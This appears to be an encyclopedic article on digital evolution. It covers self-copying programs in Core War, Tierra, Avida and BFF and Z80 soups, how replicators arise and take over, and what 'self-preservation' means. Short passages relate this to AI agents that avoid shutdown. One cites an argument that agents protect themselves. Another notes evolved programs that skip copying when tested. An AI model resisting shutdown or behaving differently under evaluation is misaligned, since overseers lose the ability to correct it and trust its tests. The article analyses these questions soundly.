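# Digital evolution and self-preservation in programs that can overwrite one another

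## Programs stored in the memory they change: background and definitions

Digital evolution is the copying, variation and selection of programs or other digital structures. Much of the field involves evolving designs for robots or circuits, but one branch studies small programs that copy themselves inside a shared computer memory, which researchers call a soup. The programs compete for space and processor time, and on many platforms they can read, run or overwrite one another. Programs that leave many copies replace those that leave few, whether or not anyone intended this.

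Programs that can overwrite one another began as a game in August 1961, when V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Laboratories proposed that players write programs to copy themselves into free parts of a computer's memory and destroy other players' programs. Bell Laboratories' *Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs* (1971) records the rules. A. K. Dewdney's Core War brought a version of the idea to a wide audience in 1984. Neither game included mutation, so the programs improved only when their authors rewrote them. Around 1990 researchers added random changes to the code and let the programs run unattended for millions of instructions. Since 2024 a group at Google has started with random bytes and waited for self-copying programs to appear.

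Some AI agents can change the files and tests around them, so the results also raise the question of whether an agent that avoids being switched off has anything in common with a 64-byte program that copied itself faster than its neighbours. A connection is far from obvious, and the question is hard to answer largely because of the words people use to describe both.

### One memory for code and data

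A computer's memory is a long row of cells, each of which has a numbered address and holds a number. That number may stand for an instruction, such as "copy", or for data, such as a count, and nothing in the cell shows which. The processor keeps the address of the next instruction in a separate place called the instruction pointer. It reads the number at that address, decodes it as an instruction, carries it out and moves the pointer on by one. Jump instructions instead set the pointer to another address, and execution continues from there.

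A cell is therefore code when the pointer reaches it and data when an instruction reads it or writes to it, and it can be both within a step or two. The one-line Core War program MOV 0 1 shows this. Addresses in the game are relative to the instruction's own position, so the instruction copies its own cell into the next one. The pointer then moves to that cell, and the copy runs. Each copy does the same, so the program moves through memory, overwriting whatever is in its path.

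A program also stops another by overwriting memory. *The Text of the Proposal* describes the proposed Core War standard of 1988, under which instructions and data are stored only in the common memory and a process halts if it executes a cell marked as data. To win, a program has to put such cells where its opponent's pointers will arrive.

On ordinary computers, the operating system typically makes a running program's code read-only and keeps programs out of each other's memory. Digital evolution platforms relax these protections, but they differ in which of three kinds of access they allow to another program's code. A program may be able to read the code (inspect or copy it), run it (send its own instruction pointer into it), or write to it (replace it).

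Tierra is a virtual computer that Ray built for evolving programs and described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Any program in Tierra may read and run another program's code, but only the program that owns a block of memory may write to it. Ray compares this rule to a cell membrane, and he introduced it because programs in simulations like Core War destroy each other on contact. Under the rule, a program can use a neighbour's copying routine without damaging it. Avida, a later platform, is stricter. Schmidgall notes in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) that each Avida program has a region of memory that other programs cannot reach.

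Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the lack of write protection matters. Coreworld, an early platform without it, lost the self-copying programs that its designers planted there. Adami, in *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, says the populations soon died because programs wrote over adjacent programs whenever they tried to copy themselves. Coreworld's designers, Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues (1989), put more weight on noise in *Core-Evolution*, since a single changed instruction was enough to stop a hand-written program from copying. Both processes were at work in the same memory, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

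A program is embedded when it sits in the same memory it acts on, so that it and its surroundings can change its code. In the theory of rational agents, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the word in a closely related sense, for an agent made of the same pieces as its environment. Such an agent therefore has to reason about itself as one more thing that can be modified. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns from rewards, is the opposite case. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as acting on its environment from outside, with a policy that no event in that environment can overwrite.

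The programs in a soup are only partly embedded. Their code is in the shared memory, but the interpreter that runs them and the queue that decides which runs next are outside it. By design, a program can rewrite itself and perhaps its neighbour, but not the interpreter or the queue. Vyssotsky's rules for Darwin also banned looking inside the "umpire", the program that tracked which program occupied which cells.

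### Replicators, mutation and lineages

A replicator is a program whose execution produces copies of itself that can copy themselves in turn. A program whose copies cannot do this is not a replicator. The program's own execution must also do the copying. In most evolutionary software, as Ray points out, the evolving entities are passive data structures, which the simulator copies if they score well.

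Telling whether a program is a replicator takes some care. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a test for the system of that name, in which 64-byte programs, called tapes, run in pairs. The test places the candidate in front of 64 random bytes and runs the two as a single program. It then places the resulting second half in front of new random bytes and runs the pair again, for five rounds in all. The test runs nine such chains from the same candidate.

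At the end, the test compares the nine final tapes. It counts the positions in their first halves where at least three tapes match the original program, and the positions in their second halves where at least three match one another. The lower count is the score, and a candidate needs 48 out of 64 to pass. The threshold allows for imperfect copies because many replicators leave some unused bytes of the other program in place. The number of rounds is odd so that the test also detects replicators that write themselves backwards every time.

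Some programs can still pass the test without being genuine replicators. Knierim and colleagues describe a program made almost entirely of two alternating bytes, with a four-byte copying routine near the front. Each run shifts the program along by two places, which leaves fifty-six bytes matching the original, but after enough runs the copying routine wraps around the end of the tape and breaks. A genuine replicator may also pass the test and then vanish from the soup before it has spread.

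Mutation is random change to a program's code. In Tierra it comes mainly from flipped bits, about one anywhere in the soup for every 10,000 instructions the system executes and about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy. Instructions also occasionally give the wrong result, for example by adding two instead of one. In an ordinary machine language, nearly all such changes would break the program. Ray therefore gave Tierra only 32 instructions, with no numbers attached. He estimates that Core War's language has around 10^11, counting each of its roughly ten instructions separately for every combination of numbers that can go with it.

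Programs that can write to one another can vary without random mutation, because each encounter may change the code of both programs. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) found that replicators took over the BFF soup about as often without random mutation as with it.

A lineage is a program together with its ancestors and descendants. In Tierra a lineage is easy to follow, because every program has one parent and the system records which. It is much harder to follow where programs overwrite each other in pieces, because a program may take its front half from one neighbour and its back half from another, and so have no single parent. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tagged individual bytes to trace where each had been copied from. In Coreworld, where any two structures that meet alter each other, Rasmussen and colleagues found it difficult even to say where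 an organism ended and its environment began.

The main platforms differ in where the first replicator comes from and what access programs have to one another.

| Platform | Year | Who supplies the first replicator | What one program may do to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core War | 1984 | The players, who write every program; not all of the programs copy themselves | Read, run and overwrite code at any address |
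| Coreworld | 1989 | The experimenters in some runs, with an eight-instruction program; nobody in runs that start from random code | Read and overwrite any address within a set distance; run whatever its pointer reaches |
| Tierra | 1991 | The experimenter, with an 80-instruction "ancestor" | Read and run its code, but not overwrite it |
| Avida | 1993 | The experimenters, usually with a 20-instruction ancestor | Nothing directly, in the usual set-up; programs compete for processor time and space |
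| BFF | 2024 | Nobody; the soup starts as random bytes | Read, run and overwrite the program it is paired with, and itself |
| Z80 soup | 2024 | Nobody; the soup starts as random bytes | The same, but only between neighbours on a grid |

The Z80 soup is named after a 1970s microprocessor. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran 16-byte programs on an emulated Z80 to check that their results did not depend on a toy language.

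### Selection with and without a fitness function

Selection happens when some programs leave more copies than others because of what their code does. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two common ways to bring it about. In one, the experimenter writes a fitness function, a score that decides which programs the system copies. To evolve a walking robot, for example, the experimenter might measure how far the robot gets under each control program before it falls over, and breed from the programs that get it farthest. In the other, there is no score, and programs compete for the limited processor time they need to run their copying code and the limited memory they need to hold the copies.

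Schmidgall gives a clear example of selection by scarcity. Each of his programs trained a small neural network to reproduce the program's own text, then wrote and launched two slightly altered offspring. The computer held at most 16 programs at a time and removed the oldest when a new one arrived. The first programs took 175 seconds on average to copy themselves. Over a run of 500 programs, the average fell to 41 seconds. No part of the system measured or rewarded speed, but slow programs tended to be removed before they finished copying.

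Ray argues that a score can never be as creative as open competition, because competing programs will find ways of exploiting each other that no experimenter would have thought to reward. That may well be right, but even without a fitness function, the designer still influences which programs survive. In Tierra, a setting determines how processor time depends on a program's length. If every program gets the same amount, short programs win because they have less to copy. When memory fills up, a routine called the reaper removes programs from the top of a queue. Programs whose instructions produce errors move towards the top, which favours code that runs without errors.

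Avida is a mixed case. Its programs copy themselves and compete, but the experimenter also chooses certain logical operations on numbers and gives extra processor time to programs that carry them out. There are 78 such operations in the version that Adami describes.

### Why the longer-lived program can lose

Selection in a soup need not favour programs that are hard to destroy, and a small calculation shows why.

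Suppose program A copies itself at a rate of 0.10 per step, so 100 copies of A produce about ten new ones each step. Other programs overwrite copies of A at a rate of 0.08 per step. Program B copies itself at 0.20 and loses copies at 0.15. The average lifetime of a copy is one divided by the rate of loss, so a copy of A lasts 12.5 steps and a copy of B about 6.7, roughly half as long.

What decides the contest is the difference between copying and loss:

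A: 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02 per step

B: 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05 per step

If A and B each start with 100 copies, 100 steps of growth at these rates produce about 720 copies of A and 13,000 of B. Selection favours B even if it begins as a single mutant among 1,000 programs, in which case it makes up half the population after roughly 240 steps.

As a real soup fills up, programs overwrite one another more often. Suppose this crowding adds the same amount to both loss rates. Once B occupies nearly all the memory, its numbers stop growing, so its loss rate must have risen from 0.15 to 0.20 to match its copying rate. The same increase of 0.05 raises A's loss rate to 0.13, above its copying rate of 0.10, so A shrinks by 3% a step and eventually dies out. This happens even though an average copy of A lasts 7.7 steps and an average copy of B lasts 5.

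Defence can still be useful. If A had some protection that brought its rate of loss below 0.05 without slowing its copying, A would grow faster than B and outcompete it. Lowering the loss rate by a given amount increases growth exactly as much as raising the copying rate by the same amount. Selection will therefore favour defence on some platforms and not on others, depending on how much defence slows copying there.

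### Four meanings of self-preservation

Writers apply the word "self-preservation" to at least four different things, and evidence for one of them is often not evidence for the rest.

Sometimes it means that a lineage persists. In the example above, B has no protection, but its lineage persists because its copies appear faster than other programs can destroy them.

Self-preservation sometimes means that one particular copy of a program goes on running. In Darwin, each species could have up to 20 protected cells, and a program that probed one of them handed control to the program it had attacked. M. D. McIlroy wrote a program only 15 cells long, so the players had to lower the limit. Otherwise the whole program would have been protected and nothing could have killed it. According to Bell Laboratories, McIlroy's program won a few rounds before the other players developed decent search strategies.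 In Tierra, no program can survive indefinitely, because background mutation eventually ruins any that the reaper does not remove first.

A third use concerns code that resists alteration. The platform may protect the code, as Tierra does with write protection, or the program may protect itself. Some Core War programs, for example, keep a spare copy of themselves, compare the two copies and replace any instruction that has changed. Mutational robustness is the degree to which a program keeps working after random changes to its code, and it differs from resistance to alteration because the changes are neither prevented nor undone.

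Finally, an agent may act to avoid shutdown because shutdown would interfere with its goal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent that takes its own vulnerability into account will act to protect itself, because being damaged or destroyed by its environment would make it less able to achieve its aims. Such an agent needs some representation of its goal and of what would happen if it stopped running. A BFF program is 64 bytes long and has neither representation. It overwrites its neighbour because the next instruction it runs is a copy instruction.

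Self-preservation can be defined as behaviour by which a program or agent prevents, delays or reverses its own removal or alteration. This covers both the repair routine and the agent with a goal without treating them as the same thing. B's success does not count, since fast copying saves no individual copy from being overwritten. Tierra's write protection does not count either, because the operating system provides it. The definition leaves the cause of the behaviour open because the behaviour alone is rarely enough to identify it. A programmer who wanted to win a game could have written a routine that repairs damaged code, selection among random variants could have produced it, or an agent might write it as a step in a plan.

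## How self-copying programs arise and take over when any code can be overwritten

BFF is convenient for following one program as it overwrites another because its rules are short. In the version that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe, the soup holds 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each. Nothing scores the programs, and their number never changes, so one program's bytes can spread only by replacing another's.

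### One interaction, step by step

Each interaction takes two programs at random, joins them end to end and runs the resulting 128 bytes as a single program. Execution starts at the first byte. Two markers, called heads, also start there and move along the 128 bytes.

Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. Four move a head one place left or right. Two increase or decrease the byte under head 0 by one, and two copy a byte from one head to the other, one in each direction. The last two are brackets that mark the start and end of a loop. If the byte under head 0 is not zero, a closing bracket sends execution back to the matching opening bracket. Otherwise, execution continues past it. The interpreter skips the remaining 246 values.

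The run stops when execution passes the last byte, fails to find a matching bracket or reaches a limit of 8,192 steps. The system then splits the 128 bytes in half and returns both halves to the soup with any changes made during the run.

Most random pairs do very little, since a random program contains only two or three instructions on average. But suppose that the front program begins with the five bytes `[{.>]` and contains no zeros. If the positions run from 0 to 127, the loop works like this:

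1. The opening bracket lets execution through, because the byte under head 0 is not zero.
2. The `{` moves head 1 one place to the left. It was at position 0, so it wraps around to position 127, the last byte of the partner.
3. The `.` copies the byte under head 0 to head 1, so position 127 now holds an opening bracket.
4. The `>` moves head 0 to position 1.
5. The closing bracket finds a byte there that is not zero and sends execution back to the start of the loop.

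The next pass copies position 1 to position 126, the one after that position 2 to position 125, and so on. After 64 passes, the partner is gone and the back half is a mirror image of the front half. Further passes only overwrite bytes with identical bytes until the run reaches the step limit.

This program is not yet a replicator, because its mirror image ends in `]>.{[`. When the mirror image later runs in front, execution reaches a closing bracket with no opening bracket before it and stops. A program avoids this problem if it has the loop at its front and the loop's mirror image at its end, because its reversal also starts with a working loop. Replicators that write themselves backwards can work this way.

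The same loop can also destroy the program that contains it. Suppose the program is in the back half, behind a partner with no instructions and no zeros. Execution runs through the partner and reaches the loop with both heads still at position 0. The loop then copies the partner's bytes over its own program. It stops only when it overwrites its own closing bracket, and by then four of the program's 64 bytes are left.

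### How often replicators took over

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran too many soups to inspect by hand, so they looked for copying with a statistic they call high-order entropy. It is the Shannon entropy of the soup, which depends only on how often each byte value occurs, minus the number of bits per byte that the soup takes up after compression. Random bytes have an entropy of 8 bits and hardly compress, so the difference is about zero. If copies of a single program made of 64 different bytes filled the soup, the entropy would be 6 bits, but the compressed soup would take up almost no space, so the difference would be close to 6. A sudden rise therefore shows that something has copied itself across much of the soup.

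In 1,000 runs from random bytes, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw replicators take over 40% of the time within about 16,000 epochs (rounds in which the programs pair up and interact). To check whether the random starting bytes had already contained a replicator, they also did short runs. Replicators took over only 3 of 1,000 soups in these, so a lucky start explains few of the takeovers. When they put a working replicator into the soup at the start, it took over 22% of the time. One reason a working replicator can still fail may be that it overwrites itself, as the loop does from the back position.

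Replicators also arose in Forth, a language in which instructions act on a stack of numbers, and in emulations of two real processors, the Z80 and the Intel 8080. They did not arise in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction that subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or less. SUBLEQ is Turing-universal, meaning that with enough memory it can carry out any computation. The researchers wrote a SUBLEQ replicator by hand, but it was much longer than the replicators that arose in the other languages. Length plausibly explains why none arose, because each additional byte that has to be right makes a replicator less likely to form by chance.

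Some computationally universal systems cannot support replicators. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) proved this in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* for a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update together by a fixed local rule. Their automaton contains moving heads that can each carry out any computation. Each head marks the cells it passes, and halts if it comes near another head or reaches a cell that another head has marked. This stops information from passing between heads, and Cotler and colleagues show that no active pattern can then keep multiplying. The result covers one specially built automaton, but it illustrates how much replication in a soup depends on access to space that something else already occupies.

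In BFF, the soup kept changing after a takeover. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe a period of "zero-poisoning" after replicators appeared. A zero under head 0 ends a copy loop, so zeros in the wrong place stop copying before it is complete. On the Z80, different replicators competed for the same grid, and programs that copied a whole block of memory with one instruction displaced earlier ones that copied through the stack.

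### Finding a replicator and spreading one

Compression reveals a replicator only after it has become common, so it cannot show when the first one appeared or whether others died out before one spread. Knierim and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2024 paper, used their direct test to separate the first appearance of replicators from their spread. The 2024 paper had argued that interaction between programs was an effective way to find replicators. The newer experiments suggest that random sampling can do at least as well if the sampler uses a suitable mix of bytes.

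They counted how many programs they had to test, on average, before the first replicator.

| Source of the programs | Programs tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| BFF interactions | 5 million (2.5 million interactions) |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions BFF writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
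| Random bytes, half of them instructions or the value 64 | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it lets the two heads more easily start exactly one program length apart, so that a copy lands in the right place without adjustment. Knierim and colleagues put the advantage of this last mix over BFF at about 25 times, which is consistent with dividing 2.5 million interactions by 94,000 programs. But each interaction changes two programs, and both then need testing, so comparing programs with programs gives a factor of about 53.

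Sampling a whole new program changes far more bytes than an interaction, which alters only 1 or 2% of them in the BFF dialect used here. Knierim and colleagues therefore also tried a process in which every byte had a small chance of mutating in each round. With the best mix of byte values and a mutation chance of 1 in 200, the first replicator appeared after 1.9 million programs, still fewer than BFF needed. When all byte values were equally likely and the chance was 1 in 100, it took 440 million.

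The advantage of random search thus depends heavily on the mix of bytes, and someone who already knew which bytes were instructions chose the best mix. BFF starts with evenly distributed bytes and shifts towards a more useful mix without that knowledge. But the mix it reaches is worse than one in which each byte has a 50% chance of being an instruction, so interaction doesn't seem to be an especially powerful search method.

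Knierim and colleagues tested whether replicators have to be built up from smaller pieces. They define a merger as an event in which a program copies a run of two or more bytes that have not been copied together before. Mergers can build on earlier mergers, so each has a depth in a family tree. In some runs, the researchers set a maximum depth and undid any interaction that exceeded it. In others, they limited the number of distinct ancestors a string could have. Replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the tightest of these limits, but they no longer took over the soup. Replicators appeared even when the researchers banned copying altogether, so that programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting one, although only 40% of those runs had produced a replicator after 50 million epochs.

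A replicator can therefore arise in BFF without interaction between programs, but it cannot take over without it, because it would have no other programs to overwrite. The counts also suggest that a replicator arises more easily than it takes over. In a soup of 131,072 programs, 2.5 million interactions amount to about 38 epochs, yet most of the 2024 runs had no takeover after 16,000 epochs. This comparison is rough because the two papers mainly used different dialects of BFF, but it fits the result from the seeded soups, where a working replicator usually failed to spread.

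### Earlier searches in Amoeba and Avida

Andrew Pargellis of Bell Laboratories had already obtained replicators from random code in the 1990s. In his first system, about one random program in 10,000 could copy itself, according to an article by Andrew Braunberg in *SIGNAL Magazine* that Harper (1996) reposted online. Pargellis had chosen the 16 instructions and limited the length of programs to make replicators likely, and single instructions carried out much of the copying process, such as allocating memory for the offspring.

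Pargellis's later platform, Amoeba, has a larger instruction set and no write protection. Greenbaum and Pargellis (2017), in *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World*, report that the mix of instructions in memory first became uneven, then short blocks of code spread, and some of these blocks combined into replicators. This looks more like gradual assembly than anything Knierim and colleagues needed to explain how replicators arise in BFF. Both findings can be right, because a system may build replicators from pieces even if a random search would have found them without the pieces.

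Amoeba also produced colonies of programs that could not replicate alone. A lone replicator needed nine essential instructions, some of them to keep its instruction pointer from leaving the program. According to *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000), programs in colonies of about 200 needed only seven each, because neighbours shared their pointers. Shorter programs are more likely to arise by chance, so the colonies formed more readily than a calculation for isolated programs would predict.

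*Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) identified the shortest replicators in Avida by testing every program of eight instructions, about 209 billion in all. Of these, 914 could replicate, or roughly one in 230 million. No program of seven instructions could. The 914 replicators then competed in 200 runs, each starting with ten copies of every replicator in one population. In 131 runs, the most common program descended from one of the three replicators that had reproduced fastest at the start.

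Programs in Avida do not overwrite each other. When a new program needs a place and no neighbouring cell is empty, the system picks one at random and removes the program in it. A few lineages still take over, so a takeover requires limited space and unequal rates of copying, but it does not require programs to destroy each other.

### How an address turned into a copying routine

Random sampling shows that replicators are common enough to find by chance, but it reveals little about how one forms inside a soup. In *Life in Z80*, Mordvintsev, Niklasson and colleagues followed the process instruction by instruction in a grid of 16-byte Z80 programs. The Z80 has a stack, an area of memory to which a "push" instruction adds two bytes at a time. In this system the stack begins at the end of the partner's memory and grows backwards, so a program that keeps pushing values gradually overwrites its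 partner.

The forerunners of the replicator relied on an instruction whose code is D7 in base 16. It pushes the processor's current address onto the stack and then jumps elsewhere. By running it repeatedly, the processor filled the partner with copies of the same two bytes, which were an address but could also run as a harmless instruction. These bytes never included D7 itself, so the partner did not receive the instruction that was writing them.

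In another pair, the instruction CD pushed an address that happened to consist of the bytes D5 and 11. As code, 11 loads the next two bytes into a pair of registers, and D5 pushes that pair onto the stack. When the processor reached a run of these bytes, it loaded D5 and 11 and then pushed them, which wrote the same two instructions into memory again. The pattern could now copy itself on its own, and it took over the whole 32 bytes.

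This type of replicator reaches the end of its own code with the copy half finished, because each round of loading and pushing uses four bytes of code and writes only two. Execution then continues into what is left of the partner. Mordvintsev and colleagues show a case where the partner contained an instruction that adds one to the first byte of memory. This changed the replicator's 11, which loads two bytes, into a 12, which stores one. After several such accidents, a different pattern had replaced most of the replicator.

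### What happens when programs also have a task

In 2026 a Google group that included several of the same researchers added a task to a Z80 soup (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*). They divided 524,288 random 32-byte programs among 32 grids and gave each grid its own polynomial to calculate, such as 2n or n² + n. In every epoch, each program had a 1 in 64 chance of having one byte changed at random.

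Before a program could interact as the front program of a pair, the system ran it alone on three inputs. If it gave the right answer each time, the interaction went ahead with a probability of up to 1, slightly lower if the program used many steps. If it failed, the probability was 0.3. The partner was usually a neighbour on the same grid, but 5% of the time it came from anywhere in the population. The system then joined the two programs, ran them for at most 512 instructions and split them again.

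Passing the test only made an interaction more likely, and the program's own code still had to do the copying. A program that could calculate its polynomial but not copy itself was therefore bound to lose to replicators, however good it was at the task. When it was in front, it calculated the answer and at best left its partner unchanged, but when a replicator was in front, the replicator overwrote it. No encounter could increase the number of such programs, and many encounters reduced it.

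Load–Push replicators, which copy themselves through the stack in the way Mordvintsev and colleagues traced, took over first. Their repeated load and push instructions fill all 32 bytes, leaving no room for arithmetic. As these replicators spread, they displaced programs that could do the task, and the number of tasks solved across the grids fell.

Replicators built on the Z80's LDIR instruction later replaced them. LDIR copies a block of memory byte by byte, without a loop in the program. Because the processor starts with suitable values in most of its registers, such a replicator needs only four bytes, two to set the partner's address and two for LDIR itself. The other 28 bytes are free for solving the task. Task performance recovered and then rose above its earlier level, and LDIR always spread before the rise.

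Cicala and colleagues repeated the experiment without the test to find out whether the tasks had caused the change. LDIR replicators still took over, but more slowly. A shortage of interactions cannot explain the delay, because every interaction went ahead without the test, giving these programs more opportunities to copy themselves in each epoch than programs that failed the test in the main experiment. Cicala and colleagues offer a more likely explanation, which is that a replicator with spare bytes can acquire a solution and then interact more often.

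The researchers also disabled LDIR and two related instructions, leaving LDD, which copies one byte at a time. A program that uses LDD has to supply its own loop, and the version they later tested takes 11 bytes. LDD replicators consistently displaced Load–Push when there were tasks, though much more slowly than LDIR had, but without tasks the change was still incomplete after ten million epochs. So the move to compact copying did not depend on LDIR, but pressure from the tasks made much more difference when the compact method was harder to build.

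The compact replicators also tolerated random changes better. To measure this, Cicala and colleagues took a standard replicator of each type, changed one byte at random and ran it next to 32 empty bytes. They repeated this cycle on the resulting program, for one, four or eight cycles in all. A trial counted as a success if the last cycle filled the empty half with an exact copy of the program, including any harmless changes it had picked up. In 100 trials at each setting, LDIR succeeded most often, followed by LDD and then Load–Push, and all the differences were statistically significant.

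Counting the working bytes in each program predicts the same order. A random change misses the four working bytes of the LDIR program 28 times out of 32, or 87.5% of the time. It misses the 11 working bytes of the LDD program about 66% of the time. Every byte of a Load–Push program is part of the copying routine, so every change hits it. Much of the difference in mutation tolerance probably comes from the number of working bytes. The trials are weaker evidence about encounters in the soup, where the partner contains code of its own.

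Having to carry even a compact copying routine made populations less likely to solve arithmetic tasks. When the system copied programs automatically, populations solved quadratic tasks in more than 96% of runs on average, compared with roughly 50 to 60% when programs had to copy themselves. For cubic tasks, the figures were 21 to 31% with automatic copying and 4 to 7% without it. Automatic copying made no errors and left all 32 bytes free for arithmetic. When programs had to copy themselves, selection preserved the copying routine even though it reduced performance on the task.

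### What kind of self-preservation a takeover is

Of the four meanings of self-preservation, a takeover most clearly shows the persistence of a lineage. By the end, nearly every program in the soup contains the same copying code, which spread by replacing other code faster than other code replaced it. The programs that solved polynomials without copying themselves show that being good at another task did not make up for failing to copy.

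No program in these experiments avoids being shut down in order to pursue a goal. Some of the programs that Cicala and colleagues evolved skip copying when the system tests them, but a jump that depends on the value in one register is enough to produce this behavior.

Programs in a full soup go on overwriting each other, so no individual copy is safe. But most of the programs are nearly identical by then, so an overwritten program is usually replaced by its own code. If a mutation breaks one copy, the next working neighbour to run in front of it will write a good copy over it. This has a similar effect to the repair routines in Core War, but the neighbour does not check for damage and would have overwritten an undamaged or unrelated program in the same way. It therefore makes more sense to count this as part of how the lineage persists than as a program repairing itself.

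LDIR replicators come closer to protecting their own code. A Load–Push program runs part of its partner's code before it has finished copying, and that code can damage it. An LDIR program in front replaces the whole partner before execution reaches it, so the partner's original code never runs. This prevents an alteration and therefore fits the broad definition of self-preservation, but only for the program in front. An LDIR replicator at the back is as exposed as any other program. It is unclear whether selection favoured LDIR for this reason, because the same four bytes also made copying more reliable and left room for the task.

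## Attack and defence by overwriting in Core War

Overwriting is the purpose of Core War, whereas programs in a BFF soup overwrite each other without being designed to. Players write programs called warriors in Redcode, a simple assembly language, and a simulator loads two or more of them at random places in a shared memory, usually of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. The memory is circular, so the last cell leads back to the first. Because all addresses are relative, a warrior has no access to its own position in the memory or its opponent's.

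A warrior starts with one process, which is an instruction pointer with a place in that warrior's queue. The warriors take turns, and on each turn the next process in the warrior's queue executes one instruction. A process dies if it executes a DAT, the instruction that marks a cell as data. A warrior loses when its last process dies. If more than one warrior is still running at the time limit, they tie.

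A warrior can create extra processes with the instruction SPL, but it doesn't get extra turns for them. As *The beginners' guide to Redcode* explains, if a warrior has three processes and its opponent has one, each of the three runs a third as often as the opponent's. Extra processes make a warrior harder to kill but slow down each part of it.

### The Imp and the Dwarf

The Imp is a self-copying one-line program, MOV 0, 1. It advances one cell per turn, leaving a trail of copies. It rarely wins because it never writes a DAT.

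The Dwarf does write DATs. In its modern form it takes up four cells, numbered here from 0:

```
0   ADD #4, 3
1   MOV 2, @2
2   JMP -2
3   DAT #0, #0
```

1. ADD adds 4 to the second number in the cell three places ahead, which is the DAT. Cell 3 now reads DAT #0, #4.
2. MOV copies the DAT. The @ sign means that the DAT's second number gives the destination, counted from the DAT itself, so the copy lands four cells further on, in cell 7.
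3. JMP sends the process back two cells, to the ADD.

The next pass puts a DAT in cell 11, the one after that in cell 15, and so on. After 2,000 passes the number has wrapped around to zero, and the Dwarf harmlessly copies the DAT onto itself. Because 8,000 is divisible by four, the bombs never land on the Dwarf's three working instructions. They leave gaps of only three cells, so within 6,000 turns they hit any longer warrior that stays in one place. A hit kills a process only if that process later runs the damaged cell.

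According to Esolang's *Redcode*, a Dwarf playing another Dwarf wins 37.5% of the time, loses 37.5% and ties 25%. The ties result from the spacing of the bombs. If the distance between the two Dwarfs is a multiple of four, which happens a quarter of the time, each one's bombs hit only the other's DAT, and neither can win. At any other distance, both are vulnerable and equally likely to land the first fatal hit.

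### When an Imp overruns a Dwarf

An Imp that reaches the Dwarf from behind copies itself into cell 0, replacing the Dwarf's ADD. The Dwarf's process may then be in cell 1 or 2, but it reaches the JMP before the Imp does and jumps back to cell 0. There it executes the Imp's instruction, MOV 0, 1, and then executes the copy it has just made. The Imp meanwhile overwrites the rest of the Dwarf. From then on both players' processes run the Imp's code around the memory, and the game is a tie because neither can kill the other.

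The Dwarf has survived under the rules of Core War, which count living processes rather than surviving code. Its working code is gone, no copy of it is running and it has no descendants. Its player still has an instruction pointer in the queue assigned by the simulator, but this pointer now spreads the opponent's code. It is hard to say what has been preserved, and none of the usual meanings of self-preservation fits this case.

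The Dwarf wins if one of its bombs hits the Imp first. Every three turns, the Dwarf places a bomb four cells beyond the last, while the Imp moves three cells. The bombs therefore gain one cell on the Imp with each bomb placed, and eventually one lands on the cell that the Imp's process is about to run. This happens before the Imp reaches the Dwarf only if the Imp starts less than about 2,000 cells ahead of it, which is a quarter of the memory. That fraction agrees with Esolang's figure of 25% wins for the Dwarf and 75% ties.

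If the Imp starts 1,000 cells ahead, for example, the fatal bomb lands after nearly 3,000 turns. By then the memory holds more than 2,200 undamaged copies of the Imp. Any of them would work if a process ran it, but no process does, so the Imp loses. In a BFF soup, those copies would be a success, because each could run in a later interaction.

### Why no strategy beats all the others

Players have developed many strategies since the Dwarf. Each of the three main types tends to beat one of the others and lose to the third, roughly as in rock, paper, scissors. Corewar Docs' *Strategies* gives code for each type and explains why this happens.

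Bombers, such as the Dwarf, write DATs across memory without looking for a target. Bombers tend to beat scanners, which check cells for signs of an opponent before they attack. A simple scanner tests every tenth cell for a number other than zero, since empty cells contain only zeros. A bomber is small, so it is hard to find, and the scanner wastes time attacking its bombs because they look like code. The scanner is also longer, which makes it easier to hit.

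Replicators tend to beat bombers. They fill memory with copies of themselves, each with its own processes, and a bomber has to destroy every copy to win. When a bomb kills one copy, the others run faster because fewer processes share the warrior's turns. One copy usually overwrites the bomber eventually.

Scanners tend to beat replicators by exploiting the same queue. They first cover the target with SPL instructions. A process that runs these creates more and more processes that do nothing useful. If a replicator has 20 working processes and acquires 1,980 useless ones, its own code gets only 1% of its turns. The scanner can then wipe the memory with DATs.

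A fourth type, the vampire, captures its opponent's processes before it kills any of them. It scatters jump instructions that lead to a section of its code called the pit. An opponent's process that runs one of these jumps then executes the vampire's code on the opponent's turns. The attack is slow, and the jumps also give the opponent's processes a path into the vampire. *My First Corewar Book* groups vampires with scanners because both are larger than bombers and tend to lose to bombers.

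Many successful warriors combine strategies. For instance, a bomber paired with Imps can attack while the Imps keep it alive for a tie. *What is Core War?* reports that one such warrior, Monster_Human_Grunt, entered an online ranking in January 2006 and survived 2,289 challenges before it dropped out. But even the best warriors have weaknesses. The same site publishes graphs of the top 50 warriors in several rankings, with a line from each warrior to the opponent that beats it by the highest score.

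Some early warriors had defences that fit the ordinary sense of self-preservation better than the Dwarf's behaviour does. One, Raidar, kept a strip of 100 cells filled with ones on each side of itself and checked both strips between attacks. If a strip had changed, Raidar copied itself to the far side of that strip and set up a new strip. David Jones, who developed the game with Dewdney, wrote one of the programs that repair themselves from a spare copy. Its two copies took turns checking each other. This worked only if the running copy was undamaged, since otherwise the repair would spread the damage.

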